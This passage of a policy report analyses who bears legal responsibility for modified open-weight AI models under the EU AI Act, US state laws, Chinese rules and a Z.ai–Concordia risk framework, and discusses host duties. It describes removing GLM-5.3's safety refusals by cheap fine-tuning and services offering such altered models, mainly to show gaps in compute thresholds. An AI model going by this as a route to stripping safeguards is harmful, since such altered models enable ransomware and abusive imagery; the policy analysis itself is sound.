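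The test has also become harder since Lambert wrote. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can take over a small company's simulated network without help. By early December, attackers had had access to GLM-5.3 for a little over three months and Kimi K3.1 Pro for one month. Criminals need time to build tools around a new model, and victims often discover a break-in months later, so attacks from this period may still come to light.

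## Who is responsible for a modified model

Breaking into a company's network is a crime whichever model the attacker used, but the police still have to find the attacker, and someone who runs a downloaded model privately leaves no account records with a provider. Lawmakers have therefore looked for others who could bear some responsibility, such as the original developer, the person who altered the model, the site that stores it, and any company that runs it for customers.

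### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company based outside the EU can also be a provider, even if it gives the model away. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must document how it built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

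These duties do little against misuse. More relevant duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". Providers of those models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below this threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models. This power matters for open models trained on a closed model's answers, because their developers don't have to count the computing that went into the closed model.

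Developers of open-weight models can avoid the documentation duties, but not the copyright ones, by using a free and open-source licence, unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude from this exemption licences that bar commercial use or require the largest users to get a separate licence. GLM-5.3's licence might not qualify because of its extra clause for cases above $10 billion. Developers may verify users' identities before a download, or forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, without losing the exemption.

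The table lists each party's duties as the European Commission (2025) interprets them. The last row comes from the Act itself, whose amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Person or company | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Provider of the model |
| Someone who modifies the model heavily | Provider of the modified model, with duties mostly limited to the modification unless the model has systemic risk |
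| Someone who modifies it lightly | Usually no duties as a model provider |
| Site that stores a model its developer uploaded | Not the provider of that model |
| Company that builds a product on the model | May be the provider of the product, which has its own rules |
| Individual with a purely personal, non-professional purpose | No duties as a user |

A criminal who uses a model for profit could hardly claim a personal purpose. But the Act's duties for professional users mostly concern matters such as human oversight and labelling, so they would add little to the criminal law.

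### How much modification makes someone a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

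Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 chip-hours, or 7.9 million chip-seconds. The Commission's formula multiplies chip-seconds by a chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed actually used. For Nvidia's H100 chip, its worked example assumes 989 trillion operations a second and 50% use. If Anthropic used similar chips, the removal took

7.9 million × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹ operations.

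For training on text, the Commission estimates computing as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The modification doesn't change the number of parameters, so a modifier exceeds the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The last row of the table applies this to the attack that taught the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* some of the missing biology.

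| Modification | Amount used | Threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refusal removal, if GLM-5.3 has systemic risk | 3.9 × 10²¹ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.12% |
| The same removal, if it does not | 3.9 × 10²¹ operations | 3.3 × 10²² | 12% |
| An experienced team's removal (600 chip-hours), if GLM-5.3 has systemic risk | 1.1 × 10²¹ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.03% |
| Biology training in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million tokens | 183 billion tokens | 0.16% |

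The 12% in the second row is almost certainly too high, because Z.ai must have used far more than 10²³ operations to train a model of that size. A modifier who can estimate the real figure has to use that estimate.

Someone could therefore remove a leading model's refusals hundreds of times without reaching the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need very little computing. The criterion also seems to apply to each modifier separately. If one group adds biology training and another removes the refusals, it is possible that neither would count as a provider, even if the resulting model is much more dangerous than the original.

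The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork, and it concedes that few modifications would currently qualify. A rule against weakening a model's refusals would target the danger more directly, but it would also apply to a hospital that weakens them by accident while training a model on medical notes.

The guidelines leave some room for a stricter reading. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test covers significant changes in systemic risk, which arguably include modifying a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refuses almost nothing. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

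It is also unclear who is responsible for a lightly modified copy. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible unless someone else markets the modified model under their own name. That exception might cover people who publish altered copies of GLM-5.3 under new names. But the Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and a hobbyist could deny that their activity is commercial. Someone who alters a copy and keeps it at home has not placed it on the market.

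For closed models, the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help decide who made a modification. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an API might therefore be responsible for the results. That would be reasonable, since the company can still filter and monitor what the modified model does.

### What changed in the EU in 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

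A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling an open model might remove the official download page but not the copies people already have.

The EU also amended the Act in July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the year's changes, mentions no change to the one-third criterion. The most important change for misuse is a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

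The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans marketing a system intended for making such images. The ban also covers a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification". Whether safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

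This ban depends on what a system can produce, not how much computing went into it, so it could apply to someone who trained an image model in an afternoon and published it. The developer of the original generator may escape responsibility if fine-tuning on a victim's photographs counts as a significant modification. Courts may have to decide whether such fine-tuning still counts when thousands of people can download the resulting model. They may also have to decide when a file of weights is an "AI system", since the Act distinguishes systems from the models inside them.

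Before the EU agreed the final text, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The requirement of "reasonable" safeguards partly meets this demand, but it still obliges providers to correct reported misuse, which is hard to do for a copy on someone else's computer.

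The ban also covers people who use a system to make such images. The exemption for personal use may cover someone acting privately, although criminal law may still apply.

Some modifiers whom the AI Act does not cover could still face civil liability. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. However, it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it compensates individuals, not companies. A victim would have to prove that the model was defective, and a safeguard that a skilled person can remove may not count as a defect.

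### The United States

President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. In 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for the time being. It also observed that authorities would struggle to monitor modifications unless the person making them "uploads the modified model publicly". President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models that July.

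The White House's later voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones. The government can also use trade powers. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, but they could not have switched off downloaded copies of an open model.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer's own fine-tuning counts towards the total, as Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) notes. Someone who uses 3.9 × 10²¹ operations to remove the refusals from another company's model has used about 1/25,000 of the California threshold, so the law does not treat them as a frontier developer.

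SB 53 does not prohibit publishing weights, but making a model available for others to modify counts as deploying it. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model or a substantially modified version of one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. These duties inform the public about a model by the time it becomes available, but they don't give the developer control over what people later do with the weights.

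New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also focuses on large developers rather than people who modify their models. Huxiu adds that an Illinois law explicitly covers development as well as deployment, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment. None of these laws would pose much legal risk to an anonymous person with a downloaded copy. Amodei's July proposal to require testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have the same limit because the duty would fall on the developer before release.

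### China and the framework Z.ai helped to write

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights. The rules are better suited to a company offering a chatbot than to a person running one privately. In separate guidance, TC260, a national standards committee, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, explain the risks to users and specify prohibited uses.

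In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It proposes four factors for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release openly.

- *Deployment environment* covers where and how people will run the model, and who can oversee them.
- *Threat source* means the people or failures that could cause harm. It includes ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own.
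- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do to make the harm possible, including what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb.

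The framework's main argument is that this threshold must be stricter for open-weight models. Provider controls remove some of the risk from a closed model. An open release reaches all four groups of users at once, and the most skilled users can remove the safeguards for the rest. The same level of model skill can therefore be acceptable behind an API but too dangerous to publish. Anthropic easily removed GLM-5.3's refusals, which supports this argument.

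The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model in full if even its altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow-zone model calls for staged or restricted access, and developers should not release a red-zone model unless a new evaluation clears it. The framework relies on an earlier document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab for the outcomes that would put a model in the red zone. It recommends an overall judgment of the four factors and gives no formula for combining them.

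The framework leaves much to the developer, particularly on resilience. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can argue that society is well prepared, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. Under the framework, the right threshold depends on the society receiving the model, but published weights reach every country at once. A release that large software companies can cope with may still be too dangerous for hospitals that take six months to install a fix.

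The framework does not commit Z.ai to applying it to its own models. It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and describes Z.ai as publishing the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its source for this is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, eleven days before the weights came out, which could describe only the company's plans. The framework does not place GLM-5.3 in any of the three zones. Z.ai's involvement still matters because a leading developer of open models has endorsed the view that open release needs a lower limit on dangerous capability. If Z.ai published its decision on its next model, with the supporting evidence, that would show whether the company means to act on that view.

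The framework leaves open who should be responsible for the harm when someone alters a published model. It recommends that those who adapt, host or build on models set up their own safety processes. Companies with a reputation to protect may do so, but someone misusing a model anonymously has no reason to.

### Whether hosts should have duties

Licences can forbid misuse, but they too are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite terms that prohibited this. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework therefore suggests that sites distributing models could check customers' identities and monitor use.

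The case for giving these sites legal duties is that they are few and easy to find. Most people who want an altered model get it from a public site, which can remove a listing even when nobody knows who uploaded it. NTIA's observation also supports this, because a private modification becomes visible when someone uploads it. A legal duty would also make removals more consistent. Hugging Face took down one altered GLM-5.3 but left similar ones up.

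Hugging Face already hosted more than two million public models in 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, and nobody could test them all. A site that faced heavy fines would probably delete any doubtful model, including those that security researchers use lawfully. An original model's restrictions also often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version, so a site may not know what it is storing.

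*The Open-Weight Paradox* also warns that restrictions can drive people to places with less oversight. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips despite American export controls. Files are much easier to smuggle than chips. But smuggling doesn't prove the controls had no effect, and removing model listings still deters casual misusers. Restrictions would also hinder researchers, who can count and study altered models only while people share them openly.

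A narrower duty would avoid much of the problem of scale, because sites would not have to inspect millions of small models. They could check the identity of anyone who uploads a modified version of one of the few most capable models, label which original it came from, and respond to complaints within a fixed time. This would miss the small image generators that people use to make sexual imagery, which are better covered by a ban based on the output, like the EU's.

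Companies that run models for customers have much less reason to object to legal duties, because they can use most of the same controls as the provider of a closed model. Abliteration.ai, for example, could not plausibly claim that it has no way to notice a customer building ransomware. Without a legal duty, careful hosts pay for filtering, and the customers they turn away go to less careful hosts.

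Duties on hosts do not affect someone who already has the weights and a suitable machine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests building controls into chips to verify or record large workloads and limit unapproved ones. These controls might eventually apply to a group running GLM-5.3 on its own servers, but they would not affect chips people already own and would do little about sexual imagery made on ordinary gaming computers. The paper also acknowledges that they raise problems for civil liberties.
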